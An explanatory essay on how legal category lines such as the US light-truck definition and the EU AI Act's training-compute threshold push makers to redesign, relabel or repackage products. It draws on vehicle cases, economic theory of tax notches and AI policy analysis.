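# How legal category definitions reshape products, from light trucks to frontier AI models

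## What a legal category is and how a product can change to fit it

The 2005 Subaru Outback was a crossover, a vehicle with the underpinnings of a car and the raised body of a sport utility vehicle. Subaru sold it as a wagon and a four-door sedan, and US fuel-economy rules classified both as trucks. A vehicle with four-wheel drive could qualify as a truck by passing four of five tests of how well it clears rough ground. *Subaru 2005 Outback Classified as Light Truck* (The Auto Channel, 2004) includes a January 2004 statement in which Subaru named the four tests the Outback passed. Subaru did not list the fifth, approach angle, which is the steepest slope a vehicle's nose can meet without scraping. A low front bumper is the usual reason a vehicle fails that test. Just Auto, relaying a Reuters report, attributed the new classification mostly to 1.1 inches of extra ground clearance. As a truck,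 the Outback fell under a lower fuel-economy standard, an average of about 21 miles per gallon across a maker's trucks, according to Grist's *Subaru Outback to Become “Light Truck” to Avoid Fuel Economy Rules*, compared with 27.5 across its cars.

Lawmakers write categories like "light truck" to put a duty on some products and spare others. The quality they care about, such as what a vehicle is for, is often hard to measure, so they define the category by features that an inspector can check. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates fuel economy. Its proposal to rewrite the standards, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), says the original idea was that cars move passengers while light trucks move cargo or operate off road. To make this checkable, the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Non-passenger automobile* (the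 official name for a light truck) covers a vehicle "capable of off-highway operation, as indicated by the fact that it" has certain drivetrain, weight and clearance features.

The words "as indicated by" mean that the features are evidence of off-road ability, and a vehicle can have the features without much of the ability. According to NHTSA, 68 percent of the light-duty fleet met the truck definition in 2025, and most of those vehicles could not realistically drive off road.

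### Lines and notches

A category line is the boundary a legal definition draws between products that carry an obligation and those that do not. Each line applies only under the law that defines it. When a manufacturer asked about a vehicle with removable rear seats, NHTSA replied that the vehicle appeared to be a light truck under the fuel economy rules, but that this implied nothing about its class under the safety standards.

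A product's legal category can also change when the product does not. The Department of Energy once listed vehicles, making up about 6 percent of 2008 sales, that would probably be reclassified from trucks to cars for the 2011 model year without any physical change. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), a final rule signed in September 2026, amends the classification of vehicles again. According to S&P Global, the 2025 proposal would require a vehicle to pass every remaining clearance test, including approach angle, to qualify as a truck through off-road ability. A low front bumper would then be enough to disqualify a vehicle on that basis.

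A notch is a line at which the cost a law imposes jumps, so that a tiny change in the product changes the bill a lot. A rule that puts a €400,000 compliance bill on every product above a certain size creates a notch, because a product just under that size owes nothing. A tax of one euro per gram of pollutant does not, because one gram less saves only one euro. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates as high as €400,000 for bringing some products into line with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence.

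The size of a notch depends on enforcement as well as on the legal text. Republicans in Congress cut the civil penalty for missing the fuel-economy standards to zero in July 2025, according to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026). The line between car and truck remains, but no fuel-economy fine now depends on it.

### Avoidance, evasion and avoision

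A maker whose product is close to a notch has a reason to move it across. Avoidance means lawfully reducing an obligation, as when a driver buys a smaller car to pay less fuel tax. Evasion means escaping an obligation unlawfully, for instance by reporting a ground clearance that the vehicle does not have. Avoision falls between the two and means following the letter of a law while defeating its purpose.

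Yew and colleagues, who apply the idea to the AI Act, count a strategy as avoision only if it complies with the law's wording, runs against its intent in some way, and makes economic sense for the firm. In their account, a firm has a reason to avoid the Act's duties, because compliance is expensive, and an equally good reason to stay within its wording, because fines for violations can reach €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue.

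The condition about intent is the hard one to apply, because laws tend to have more than one purpose. According to its preamble, the AI Act is meant both to promote innovation and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A developer that publishes a model openly to qualify for lighter duties may serve the first aim and damage the second. The Outback's change of category can also be judged in two ways. Moving a family wagon out of the car standard defeated the standard's purpose if that was to save petrol, but the extra 1.1 inches of clearance served the truck category's purpose at least a little if that was to make room for vehicles that can handle rough ground. Calling a change of category avoision therefore requires a judgement about what the law was for, in addition to the fact that the product changed category.

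### Four ways to change category

The most visible response is to redesign the product. According to CBS News, Chrysler built its PT Cruiser on the platform of a small car, the Dodge Neon, but a flattened rear floor with removable seats was enough for regulators to accept it as a truck.

Relabelling changes a product's description, not the product itself. A maker might sell a van with a second row of seats but call the seats "optional", hoping that regulators will measure the cargo space as if they were not there. The Code of Federal Regulations now prevents this by requiring the measurement to include any seat that comes with the vehicle, whatever the maker calls it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Light truck* (2007) has no such clause, so rule-writers added it later, presumably because they had seen makers try this or thought they might.

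A maker can split a product into parts that fall on different sides of a legal category's boundary, or that are each too small to cross it. Yew and colleagues imagine a video-labelling service whose AI components run outside the EU. They pass their labels to a rule-based program, also outside the EU, so only that program's output reaches European users.

Repackaging changes how the maker sells or releases a product without changing the product itself. A developer could release a model under an open-source licence to claim the AI Act's exemption while withholding the documentation that would make the model useful to anyone else, a practice known as open-washing.

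Yew and colleagues also describe a "human veneer", a person placed between an AI system and its effects so that the firm can argue the system has no autonomy. Adding this person partly redesigns the service and partly redescribes it, and may do little for safety, since people tend to rely too much on machine advice.

The four differ in how they affect the danger lawmakers were worried about. Relabelling does not change it. A redesign may reduce it a good deal, sometimes as lawmakers hoped: if a company shrinks a dangerous product until it is no longer dangerous, and so escapes a duty meant for dangerous products, the law has worked. A redesign is a problem when it changes the measured feature without reducing the danger.

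When a maker only relabels a product, the motive is fairly easy to identify because the product itself has not changed. The motive for a redesign is harder to identify because a redesign usually changes many features at once, and the maker can cite any of them as the reason.

### The AI terms

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training sets those values: a computer runs the function on examples, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (FLOP is a quantity of work. The similar-looking FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip.)

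For the usual design of language model, engineers estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the model trains. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out the adjustments.

Compute matters here because legislators have used it to set legal thresholds. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters stays under that threshold if it is trained on 16.6 trillion tokens (9.96 × 10^24 FLOP) but crosses it if it is trained on 16.7 trillion (1.002 × 10^25 FLOP). The threshold is a notch because it separates two models that no user could tell apart.

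Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually with far less compute than the original run, to give it a skill or a style of responding. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller model can pick up much of the larger one's ability with relatively little compute. Both complicate any count of training operations, because someone has to decide whether to include the compute used to train the earlier or larger model.

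Release is the way a developer lets others use a model. The developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, keep them on its own servers and sell access over the internet, or keep the model for internal use only. A car maker has far fewer choices in how it sells a car, so repackaging is likely to matter more for AI than it did for vehicles.

A model also differs from a system built on it. ChatGPT is a system that joins a model to a chat window, standing instructions, filters, and tools such as web search. The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models, and Yew and colleagues see this separation as an opening for firms to relabel products. The Act treats certain educational uses as high-risk and puts heavy duties on systems intended for them. A firm could instead present much the same product as a general-purpose model that is good at teaching, among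 other things.

### Fitting a category and being designed for it

There is not much direct evidence about which of these responses to expect from AI developers. Yew and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was so far little documentation of avoision under the AI Act, and they used precedents from other fields to make their predictions plausible. The strength of such predictions therefore depends largely on what a precedent can prove.

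In one of their examples, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that fell outside the definition. The duties the EU imposed did not apply to such crops. But plant breeders had been using radiation and chemicals for decades before the first EU directive on the subject in 1990, so the existence of these crops does not show that the definition caused them. The rule may have made an old technique more attractive, but showing this would require evidence that breeders used it more often after the rule than they otherwise would have.

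The Outback is a less clear case. In *Go Truck Yourself* (2004), the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, accused Subaru of making small design adjustments to exploit a loophole. Subaru answered that buyers wanted the features of a sport utility vehicle and, according to WardsAuto's *New Outback Lineup Evolves Into Trucks*, insisted that this was its only motive. But Subaru's own statement called customer demand the "primary reason", which leaves room for others, and said the new Outback "was designed to be a light duty truck". WardsAuto also observed that the launch stressed performance more than truck-like features, which doesn't fit the company's account well. Subaru seems to have had the definition in mind. It is less clear whether the definition changed the car, since Subaru could have wanted the higher body for its buyers and also welcomed the classification. Nobody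 can settle this, because we can't see the Outback that Subaru would have built if trucks had faced the same standard as cars.

Documents from before a design is final are somewhat better evidence that a legal definition influenced it. Saab once asked NHTSA to confirm that a vehicle still "in the design stage" would count as a light truck, so the company was consulting the definition while it could still change the vehicle. In 2025, NHTSA made a much broader claim, that most light trucks carry additional features "solely to meet regulatory definitions". The agency knows the industry well, but it was arguing for a new rule, and "solely" is a very strong claim about vehicles that millions of people chose to buy.

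The other kinds of evidence have different limits. Economic theory can predict when moving a product across a category boundary would be profitable, and a close reading of a statute can reveal which moves its wording allows, but neither can show that anyone made such a move. Technical experiments can show that a move is feasible. If a model trained with less compute than a legal threshold matches one trained with more, the threshold is easy to stay under, but the experiment doesn't show whether any company stayed under it because of the law.

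Statistical studies come nearest to the missing comparison because they cover a whole market at once. Bunching is an excess of products or firms just on the more favorable side of a notch, with a gap on the other side. It is hard to explain by taste, especially if it appears when the notch appears and shifts when the line shifts, but it reveals little about any single product. Court files and design records are better for studying single products because they may contain the maker's reasons in its own words, though the cases that reach court are seldom typical and companies choose what they write down. The conduct of AI companies bears most directly on the question, but it is also the thinnest evidence, partly because the laws are so new.

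## Theory: why a legal line changes what is made

In most economic theory about taxes, the list of products is fixed, and only the amount people buy of each changes when some cost more. This leaves out products that exist only because of where a legal line falls. Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod (2017), in *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation*, built a model in which the list can change. They wrote it for sales taxes, but they expect the same effects from many regulations.

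### Products as bundles of features

The model builds on the economists W. M. Gorman and Kelvin Lancaster's idea that people want a product's characteristics rather than the product itself. A car, for instance, offers some carrying capacity and some style. On a chart with capacity on the horizontal axis and style on the vertical axis, every possible car is a point. A new product is a point that no maker has picked before.

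The law draws a line across this chart. In the simplest version the line is horizontal, and the tax rate is high for cars with more than a set amount of style and low for all others. Officials can then classify a car that did not exist when legislators wrote the law, which is a large part of why real tax codes describe features instead of listing products.

Each buyer in the model has a different taste for style, buys one car, and can get any mix of features at cost from competing firms. Suppose the government raises the tax rate on cars above the line. Buyers who wanted little style buy the same car as before. Buyers whose favourite car was slightly over the line give up a little style, which hardly matters to them, and save the whole difference in tax. Buyers with a stronger taste for style have to give up more to stay at the line, until at some point a buyer is indifferent between doing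 so and paying the higher rate for a much more stylish car. Nobody buys a car between the line and that one, so firms make none, which leaves cars bunched at the line and a gap just above it.

Gillitzer and colleagues call the loss of the products in the gap "tax-driven product destruction". It happens whenever the line runs through a range of products that people want. Tax-driven product innovation happens only when the line also pushes buyers toward a mix of features that nobody was selling. Some mixes aren't sold because there is no natural demand for them (the paper's example is a cross between an exercise machine and strong whiskey), but a big enough tax difference can create that demand.

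Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, and makers built a three-wheeled motorcycle with long benches for up to eight passengers. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, a panel truck with glass windows in place of the panels and upholstered seats in the back soon appeared on the market. American arrow makers, who owed an excise tax on shafts of 18 inches or more, made shafts of 17.9 inches. These anecdotes don't test the model. Tax may not fully explain the Indonesian design, since three-wheeled passenger vehicles are common in other Asian countries too, but the arrow length is harder to explain any other way.

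### Jumps in quantity and jumps in kind

Slemrod's *Buenas notches* (2013) distinguishes quantity notches, which depend on how much of something a person has, from notches that depend on what kind of thing it is. Jerusalem's property tax had a quantity notch. In one zone in 2010, an apartment larger than 120 square metres was taxed at a higher yearly rate on its entire area, which added about 1,680 shekels to the bill. Slemrod repeats a story that some people split the purchase, buying two smaller apartments side by side and knocking down the wall between them.

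A characteristic notch determines which category a thing belongs to. Most depend on several features, some of them hard to measure. US tax officials, for example, use twenty factors to tell an employee from an independent contractor. A few depend on one number, like the US gas guzzler tax, which rises in steps as a car's fuel economy falls. The training-compute threshold in the EU's AI Act is closer to the gas guzzler tax, so a developer can calculate fairly precisely how far a planned model is from the line.

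### A worked example

Suppose a law imposes a cost of 10 units on every product above a line. Moving a product d steps from its preferred design costs 0.1 × d² units, including engineering and any loss in the product's value to buyers. Because the distance is squared, small changes cost little, while large ones cost much more. Suppose products are spread evenly above the line, with 30 per step.

A maker can get a product three steps above the line below it for 0.9 units, so it redesigns the product. The redesign costs 8.1 at nine steps and 10, the same as the duty, at ten. At eleven steps it would cost 12.1, so the maker leaves the product alone and pays the duty. All 300 products within ten steps therefore move. Their makers avoid 3,000 units of duty and spend about 1,000 on redesign. If the duty is a tax, the 3,000 stays with the makers instead of going to the government, while the 1,000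 is a loss because it is spent on designs that nobody preferred.

In general, if P is the size of the jump, k the cost factor (0.1 here) and n the number of products per step, then

farthest move = √(P / k)

total redesign cost = n × P × √(P / k) / 3

The table shows what happens when the terms change.

| Case | Farthest product that moves | Products that move | Total redesign cost |
|---|---|---|---|
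| Jump of 10 | 10 steps away | 300 | 1,000 |
| Jump of 20 | 14.1 steps away | 424 | 2,830 |
| Jump of 10, redesign at half the cost | 14.1 steps away | 424 | 1,410 |
| Duty rising by 0.5 a step, up to 10 | 21.3 steps away | 638 | 370 |

Doubling the penalty nearly triples the waste, because the additional products that makers redesign are the farthest from the line and need the most change. Cheaper redesign also raises the total. Each product costs less to move across the line, but makers move more products, until the farthest of them again costs the full 10 units. The average cost per moved product is a third of the penalty, however cheap redesign becomes.

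In the last row the duty rises gradually and reaches the full 10 units at twenty steps. A maker now saves 0.5 units of duty for every step the product moves back. After two and a half steps, moving further costs more than it saves, so the maker stops there. More than twice as many products change as under the jump, but each changes only slightly, and the waste falls by almost two thirds.

### Why laws jump anyway

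Gillitzer and colleagues argue that a government able to set a separate rate for every possible product would never choose a tax that jumps at a line. It could instead make the tax rise continuously across the gap, steeply enough that products above the gap stay where they are. Some of the products bunched at the line would then move back up into the gap, where they would be taxed a little more and suit their buyers better.

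In the worked example, a ramp steep enough to stop the product at ten steps from sliding down is also too steep to draw any product up from the line. The gentler ramp in the table reduces the waste, but it collects about 2,640 units from the products it affects, compared with 3,375 from the same products under the jump. Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of raising the missing money another way.

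Real governments cannot set a separate rate for every product. With only two rates available, Gillitzer and colleagues find that some jump between them is nearly always best, because one group of buyers usually responds less to tax than the other, and taxing that group more does less damage. Fox and Goldin (2020), however, argue in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* that tax law could often replace a sharp line with a sliding scale, so that a small change in circumstances leads to a small change in treatment.

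Some legal duties cannot be applied in part. Slemrod gives the example of simplified value-added tax rules for small firms, where it is hard to imagine a gradual transition to the full rules. Intermediate cases may also be hard to rank. *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality* (2021) argues that courts make either/or decisions because they generally cannot rank such cases, even roughly. It is not obvious, for instance, whether a low vehicle with four-wheel drive is more of a truck than a tall one without it.

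Training compute is a single number, so models are easy to rank by it. The duties may be hard to divide, since half a safety evaluation might be worth very little. A lawmaker can still use several smaller jumps. In the worked example, replacing one jump of 10 with two jumps of 5, set well apart, cuts the waste from 1,000 to about 710.

### Where to put the line

If there has to be a jump, its position matters. Gillitzer and colleagues find the best position by asking what happens when the government raises the line slightly. Everyone bunched at the line can now buy something a little closer to what they wanted. But some buyers who were only just willing to pay the high rate drop down to the line, and the government loses the difference in tax. It recovers a little of that loss because the buyers at the line now spend somewhat more at the low rate. The line is in the best position when the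 gain to the bunched buyers equals the net loss of revenue.

The practical rule is therefore to draw the line where few people would jump across it, perhaps at a mix of features that hardly anyone likes. In the worked example, having 3 products per step near the line instead of 30 would cut the waste from 1,000 to 100.

An earlier paper by Kleven and Slemrod, *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation and tax-driven product innovation* (2009), reached the stronger conclusion that the best lines prevent tax-driven products altogether, so that the goods on sale are the ones people would want without the tax. That result depended on particular assumptions about how new goods are created. In the 2017 model, it can be worth accepting some distorted products to raise revenue where buyers respond least.

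In *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*, Weisbach (1999) criticizes courts and officials for seeking the true meaning of words like "corporation" or "debt" when they should ask how people will respond to a definition. His formal model in *An Efficiency Analysis of Line Drawing in the Tax Law* (2000) supports taxing a thing like its closest substitute. If a new financial instrument competes mainly with shares, the law should tax it like shares, because otherwise investors will switch to it for the tax saving alone.

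His main example is the line between corporations, whose profits the US taxed twice, and partnerships, whose profits it taxed once. Officials used to apply four tests, one of which was whether the business would outlive its members. Lawyers could design a business to fail these tests. For example, they wrote into the founding documents that a member's death or withdrawal would dissolve the business, and the members agreed among themselves not to let that happen. In the 1990s the Treasury dropped the tests and relied mainly on whether investors could trade shares in the business publicly, because public trading is much harder to give up.

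A line can also be too hard to avoid, at least if the aim is to reduce waste. Weisbach imagines one rule that a single firm escapes at a cost of $99 and another that four firms escape at $20 each. The second rule has more avoiders but wastes only $80, and in his example it also raises more revenue. A rule with more avoiders cannot waste less in the worked example above, where products are evenly spread and all face the same redesign costs. It can when firms differ a lot, so the number of avoiders alone is a poor guide to the waste.

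These rules are of limited help in setting a threshold on training compute, since any number will separate some nearly identical models. A legislator can at most put the threshold in a range where developers are planning few models, and they may soon plan more there.

### What makes steering strong

The formula for the farthest move also shows when a legal line will reshape a market. The most obvious condition is a large net jump in cost, meaning the burdens of being in the category minus the benefits. Fennell (2020) points out in *Sizing Up Categories* that offsetting consequences weaken the incentive to manipulate a classification. For example, a category that carries a duty of 10 and an advantage worth 4 gives producers the same incentive as a jump of 6.

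The cost factor k combines the expense of changing the feature with how much buyers mind the change. Both were low for the old corporate tests, because a lawyer could alter a clause at little expense and investors got much the same business either way. If a test depends on a feature buyers care about, a maker loses sales by changing that feature, so k is high even when the engineering is easy.

Customers do not see how much compute was used to train a model and have no reason to care, but they do care what the model can do, and more compute usually makes it more capable. A developer can therefore stay under a compute threshold without much sacrifice only if it has another way to get the same performance.

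The formula also assumes that a redesigned product always escapes the duty. Suppose instead that officials can look past a product's form and treat three out of four redesigned products as still above the line. The expected saving from a redesign falls from 10 to 2.5, so only products within five steps of the line are redesigned, and total spending on redesign drops from 1,000 to 125. Steering is therefore much stronger when officials have little power to look past form, though giving them more of that power makes the law less predictable.

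Slemrod (2008), in *Toward a Theory of Optimal Tax Systems*, argues that governments partly determine how strongly people respond to a tax, because the response depends on enforcement and on how the law defines what it taxes. He suggests measuring a "tax line elasticity", meaning how strongly behaviour responds when the law moves the line between two categories.

### When steering is the aim

So far the example has treated all redesign as waste, which assumes that the measured feature is unrelated to the harm the law is meant to prevent. Suppose instead that each step a product moves down prevents 1 unit of harm. The 300 products that move go down five steps on average, so they prevent 1,500 units of harm at a cost of 1,000.

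If each step prevents only half a unit of harm, the benefit is 750 and the law does more damage than good. Short moves are still worthwhile, since moving a product two steps costs 0.4 units and prevents 1 unit of harm, but moving one nine steps costs 8.1 and prevents only 4.5. Products more than ten steps above the line, which are the most harmful, do not change at all. A charge of half a unit per step with no upper limit would work better, because every product far enough above the line would move two and a half steps, each preventing 1.25 units of harm at a cost of about 0.63.

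Slemrod reports a calculation, made with a co-author, of how carmakers responded to notched fuel-economy policies such as the gas guzzler tax. On average, the notches rewarded makers at a rate of $4,720 for each extra mile per gallon, when the benefit to society justified about $800. Makers close to a notch spent too much to get over it, and those far from one had little reason to do anything. Net of the makers' costs, the response left society worse off, and the loss was five times the gain a smooth charge would have brought. The waste came from the notches rather than from the choice of feature, since fuel economy was exactly what the policies were meant to improve.

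### What the models leave out

Weisbach concedes that formal models of this kind assume the analyst knows everything relevant. Legislators rarely know what redesign costs or how many products are near a proposed line, and makers may not know either. Slemrod describes research on Pakistan's income tax in which many wage earners stayed in ranges where earning slightly less would have left them with more money after tax. They may not have noticed or been able to adjust their pay. A legal line can therefore change products less than these models predict, especially at first.

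The effect of a legal line may get stronger over time. Slemrod notes that firms invest in the ability to respond to taxes, and that an industry of advisers develops products that fall just on the lower-taxed side of a line. This happened with corporate tax, where the limited liability company, the most important device for getting around the four tests, appeared only in the 1980s, decades after the tax. Gillitzer and colleagues consider only new combinations of features that firms already know how to produce, not technical invention. They also assume perfect competition, which poorly describes a market with a handful of large AI developers.

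The line in these models also stays fixed while makers respond to it. Lawmakers can move it, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that they write AI thresholds that are easy to update. In the worked example, take a product eight steps above the line whose maker has spent 6.4 units to get below it. If the lawmaker lowers the line by five steps before the duty falls due, getting below it again would cost another 10.5 units. The maker pays the duty of 10 instead, and the 6.4 units are wasted. A maker who expected this would not have redesigned the product, so a credible threat to move the line discourages some redesign. It also makes planning harder for firms that never intended to avoid the duty.

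Firms can also try to move the line. Standard tax theory assumes a government that wants what is best for the public, but Slemrod thinks critics have argued convincingly that officials have interests of their own. In the example, raising the line by ten steps would be worth 3,000 units to the makers. The nearest 300 products would no longer need redesigning, which saves 1,000, and the next 300 could escape the duty by redesigning, which saves another 2,000. Together the makers could spend almost 3,000 units on lobbying and still come out ahead, and the model's count of waste excludes that spending.

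## Design records: vehicles built to fit US and EU categories

Vehicle rules are a good place to look for the behaviour these models predict, because the legal tests use lengths, angles, weights and seat layouts that anyone can compare with the vehicles on sale. Some designs match a test so closely, or match such an unusual number, that explanations other than designing to fit the rule are hard to believe, though a match alone does not prove motive.

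### The American test

A vehicle can qualify as a light truck because of what it carries or where it can drive. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it meets the first test if it is designed to do any one of five things: carry more than ten people, provide temporary living quarters, carry goods on an open bed, have more room for cargo than for passengers, or convert to cargo use when its seats are folded or removed. A pickup with a cabin for five and a very short bed qualifies because of the bed, however its owner uses it.

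Since model year 2012, the seat route has been open only to vehicles with at least three rows of seats as standard equipment. The seats that fold or come out must leave a flat surface running to the back of the vehicle. An optional third row does not count, so a maker using this route has to put the extra seats in every vehicle, including those for buyers who would rather have the space.

The off-road route has two parts. The vehicle must have four-wheel drive or a gross weight rating above 6,000 pounds (the weight of the vehicle plus its maximum load), and it must also pass four of these five tests:

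| Measure | Minimum | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Approach angle | 28 degrees | Steepest slope the nose can meet without scraping |
| Breakover angle | 14 degrees | Sharpest crest the vehicle can cross without scraping between its axles |
| Departure angle | 20 degrees | Steepest slope the tail can leave without scraping |
| Running clearance | 20 cm | Height of the underbody above the ground |
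| Axle clearances | 18 cm, front and rear | Height of the lowest part of each axle |

A crossover with two rows of seats and a weight rating below 6,000 pounds needs four-wheel drive to count as a truck. If the maker also sells it with front-wheel drive, that version can count as a car, even though the two look alike. The truck version burns more fuel because four-wheel drive adds weight and friction, but it has to meet an easier standard.

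### What "primarily" meant

The breadth of the truck category goes back to one word in the 1975 law that created the fuel-economy programme. According to a June notice from NHTSA (2025), the law defines a passenger automobile as one that the Secretary of Transportation decides is manufactured "primarily" to carry up to ten people. It excludes from this category vehicles that have a significant feature for off-highway use and either four-wheel drive or a weight rating above 6,000 pounds. Congress defined trucks, which the law calls non-passenger automobiles, as all automobiles that are neither passenger automobiles nor work trucks.

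When NHTSA wrote its definitions in 1977, it took "primarily" to mean "chiefly" rather than "substantially". Carrying people is a substantial purpose of nearly every vehicle, including most pickups, so reading the word as "substantially" would have left very few trucks. A vehicle built equally for people and cargo is not chiefly for people, so it fell outside the car category.

The Code of Federal Regulations still had the 1977 wording for passenger automobiles in 2014. The wording was reasonable for a market in which people mostly used vans and pickups for work, but it also let a maker move a family vehicle out of the car category by giving it a plausible second use. The seat rule specified what counted as a second use.

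### Station wagons and the PT Cruiser

According to NHTSA (2025), the separate standards for cars and trucks nearly ended station wagon production by leading manufacturers to replace wagons with minivans and crossovers. A wagon counts as a car, but its large cargo area makes it heavier than a sedan and increases its fuel use, so it lowers the average fuel economy of a manufacturer's car fleet. A minivan meets many of the same family needs and counts as a truck.

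The shift from wagons to minivans fits the incentive, but minivans also have more room and are easier to climb into, so families might have switched under a single standard too. The decline of a whole body style over many years is weak evidence of a legal definition's effect, because fashion, incomes and fuel prices were changing at the same time.

The Chrysler PT Cruiser is better evidence because its features match the wording of the rule. Before the three-row requirement, a vehicle could qualify as a light truck if its owner could remove the seats, with simple tools if necessary, to leave a flat floor. The PT Cruiser had two rows, a flat rear floor and removable seats. Some buyers surely liked these features because they made the back of a small car much more useful. But Chrysler also had a reason, largely unrelated to the PT Cruiser's own fuel economy, to want it classified as a light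 truck.

Each standard applies to a fleet's average, so a model's category affects both the car and truck averages. Suppose a maker sells 100,000 cars averaging 28 miles per gallon and 100,000 trucks averaging 20.3, then adds 25,000 vehicles of a new model that gets 25. The standards are those the Outback faced, 27.5 for cars and about 21 for trucks. A fleet's average is the number of vehicles divided by the gallons they would use if each drove one mile.

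New model counted as a car:

cars = 125,000 / (100,000/28 + 25,000/25) = 27.3, trucks = 20.3

New model counted as a truck:

cars = 28, trucks = 125,000 / (100,000/20.3 + 25,000/25) = 21.1

Both fleets miss their standards in the first case and meet them in the second, although the vehicles and the fuel they burn are identical. A small, fairly economical vehicle is therefore especially valuable in the truck category, because it offsets the higher fuel consumption of large pickups.

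The fines of that period show roughly what a change of category was worth. A maker owed $5.50 per vehicle in a fleet for each tenth of a mile per gallon by which the fleet fell short of its standard. The car and truck standards were 6.5 miles per gallon apart, or 65 tenths. For a maker already paying fines on both fleets, moving one vehicle from car to truck therefore saved roughly 65 × $5.50, or about $360. That was enough to pay for a flatter floor or an extra inch of ground clearance, but not to make up for a design that buyers disliked. A maker determined to meet every standard would have valued the move by what it would otherwise spend on better engines. Cuccio (2026), in *Your Truck Could Be Considered A 'Car' Thanks To This Federal Rule*, describes this benefit as a saving in research and development time.

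Chrysler stopped making the PT Cruiser in 2010, shortly before vehicles with two rows of seats became unable to qualify as light trucks through their seating. After the rule change, manufacturers still had an incentive to have their vehicles classified as trucks. Smaller crossovers could qualify only through their off-road features, while makers of larger ones had a reason to make the third row standard.

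Other laws can make the opposite classification attractive. For example, Ford imported the Transit Connect van with rear seats so that customs would treat it as a passenger vehicle.

### Standards that vary with size

The early standards required the same average fuel economy from every maker, whatever size of vehicle it sold. According to NHTSA, manufacturers responded by making vehicles smaller and lighter, which raised the risk of injury or death in a crash for people in the smaller vehicles. The agency responded by tying each vehicle's target to its footprint, the area of the rectangle between its four wheels. A vehicle with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and 1.6 metres between its left and right wheels has a footprint of 4.32 square metres.

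A vehicle with a larger footprint has a lower target in miles per gallon. A maker's standard is an average of the targets for the vehicles it sells, so a company that sells mostly large vehicles has an easier standard than one that sells small ones. Shrinking a vehicle no longer does much to help a maker meet its standard, because the vehicle's target rises as it gets smaller. NHTSA credits the change with "some positive effect".

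The same slope rewards a maker for moving the wheels further apart. As with the gradually rising duty in the worked example, many products change a little and none cluster at a threshold. This makes the response harder to detect. A designer who adds three centimetres to a wheelbase might want more legroom, more stability or a lower target, and there would be no cluster of vehicles at a particular size to suggest that the target was the reason.

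Footprint-based standards kept the notch between cars and trucks, because each category has its own target curve. Two vehicles with the same footprint have different targets if only one qualifies as a truck.

### The low bumpers

In its December 2025 proposal, NHTSA complained that 68 percent of the fleet met the truck definition and also examined which off-road measures vehicles failed. Among vehicles that met exactly four of the five measures, 98.9 percent failed the approach angle. The minimum is 28 degrees, and some had as little as 14.

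If a vehicle's tyres have a radius of 35 cm and the lowest edge of its front bumper is 70 cm ahead of the centre of the wheel, that edge has to be about 33 cm above the ground for an approach angle of 28 degrees, but only about 16 cm for 14 degrees. Raising the bumper that far changes the look of the vehicle and lets more air underneath, which tends to increase fuel use. A maker of family crossovers would probably like to skip the approach angle test more than any of the other four.

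In practice, automakers use the option to fail one test to ignore the approach angle. This supports NHTSA's view that the test is poor at identifying off-road vehicles, since a vehicle with its nose 16 cm from the ground will scrape on slopes that a real off-roader climbs easily.

The share of vehicles that fail the approach angle is much weaker evidence that the definition shaped the vehicles. Makers would choose a low bumper for a road vehicle even without the definition. Only the features that pass, such as the 20 cm of running clearance, might be there to satisfy the regulator. If many crossovers had clearances between 20 and 20.5 cm and few had clearances just below 20 cm, it would be hard to attribute the pattern to buyers' tastes. Researchers have found this kind of clustering at the boundaries of Japan's weight classes. The share of vehicles that fail doesn't show whether American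 clearances cluster in the same way.

### What NHTSA proposed and adopted

NHTSA's proposal would have dropped one of the five measures and required a vehicle to pass all of the other four. It would also have replaced the third-row route with a score based on how much a vehicle can carry and tow. According to S&P Global, the score adds payload to towing capacity, counts towing more heavily, and has a threshold of 5,500 pounds.

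S&P Global expected the score to keep some versions of the Chevrolet Tahoe, Ford Expedition and Toyota Sequoia in the truck category. These large vehicles have a separate frame under the body, which suits them to heavy towing. Three-row vehicles without such a frame, including the Ford Explorer and Hyundai Palisade, were less likely to reach the threshold. Many smaller crossovers would probably count as cars too.

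NHTSA signed the final rule on 25 September 2026, to take effect 60 days after its publication. The new classification begins with model year 2030, two years later than NHTSA had proposed, according to the South Korean reporter 송 (2026) in *美 'SUV 룰'이 바뀐다…현대차, 규제 완화 속 새 변수*. To qualify through off-road ability, a vehicle will then need four-wheel drive or the required weight rating, and must pass all four remaining measures. A separate route based on carrying and towing capacity remains. 송 does not discuss the third-row route.

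The Department of Transportation expects the change to shift the fleet's regulatory classification from about 30 percent cars and 70 percent trucks to about 70 percent cars and 30 percent trucks. This shift does not require any buyer to choose a different vehicle.

Estimates for individual companies show how much the category matters. 송 reports that NHTSA's model puts Hyundai's required average at 34.9 miles per gallon for model year 2029 and 38.5 for 2030. Kia's rises from 34.8 to 38.9. Both rise by only 0.4 the following year, so nearly all of the jump seems to come from reclassification. Hyundai is heavily exposed because the Tucson and Santa Fe sport utility vehicles made up about 40 percent of its US sales in the first eight months of 2026. The figures are forecasts that depend on what the companies sell, and neither company has to meet those exact numbers.

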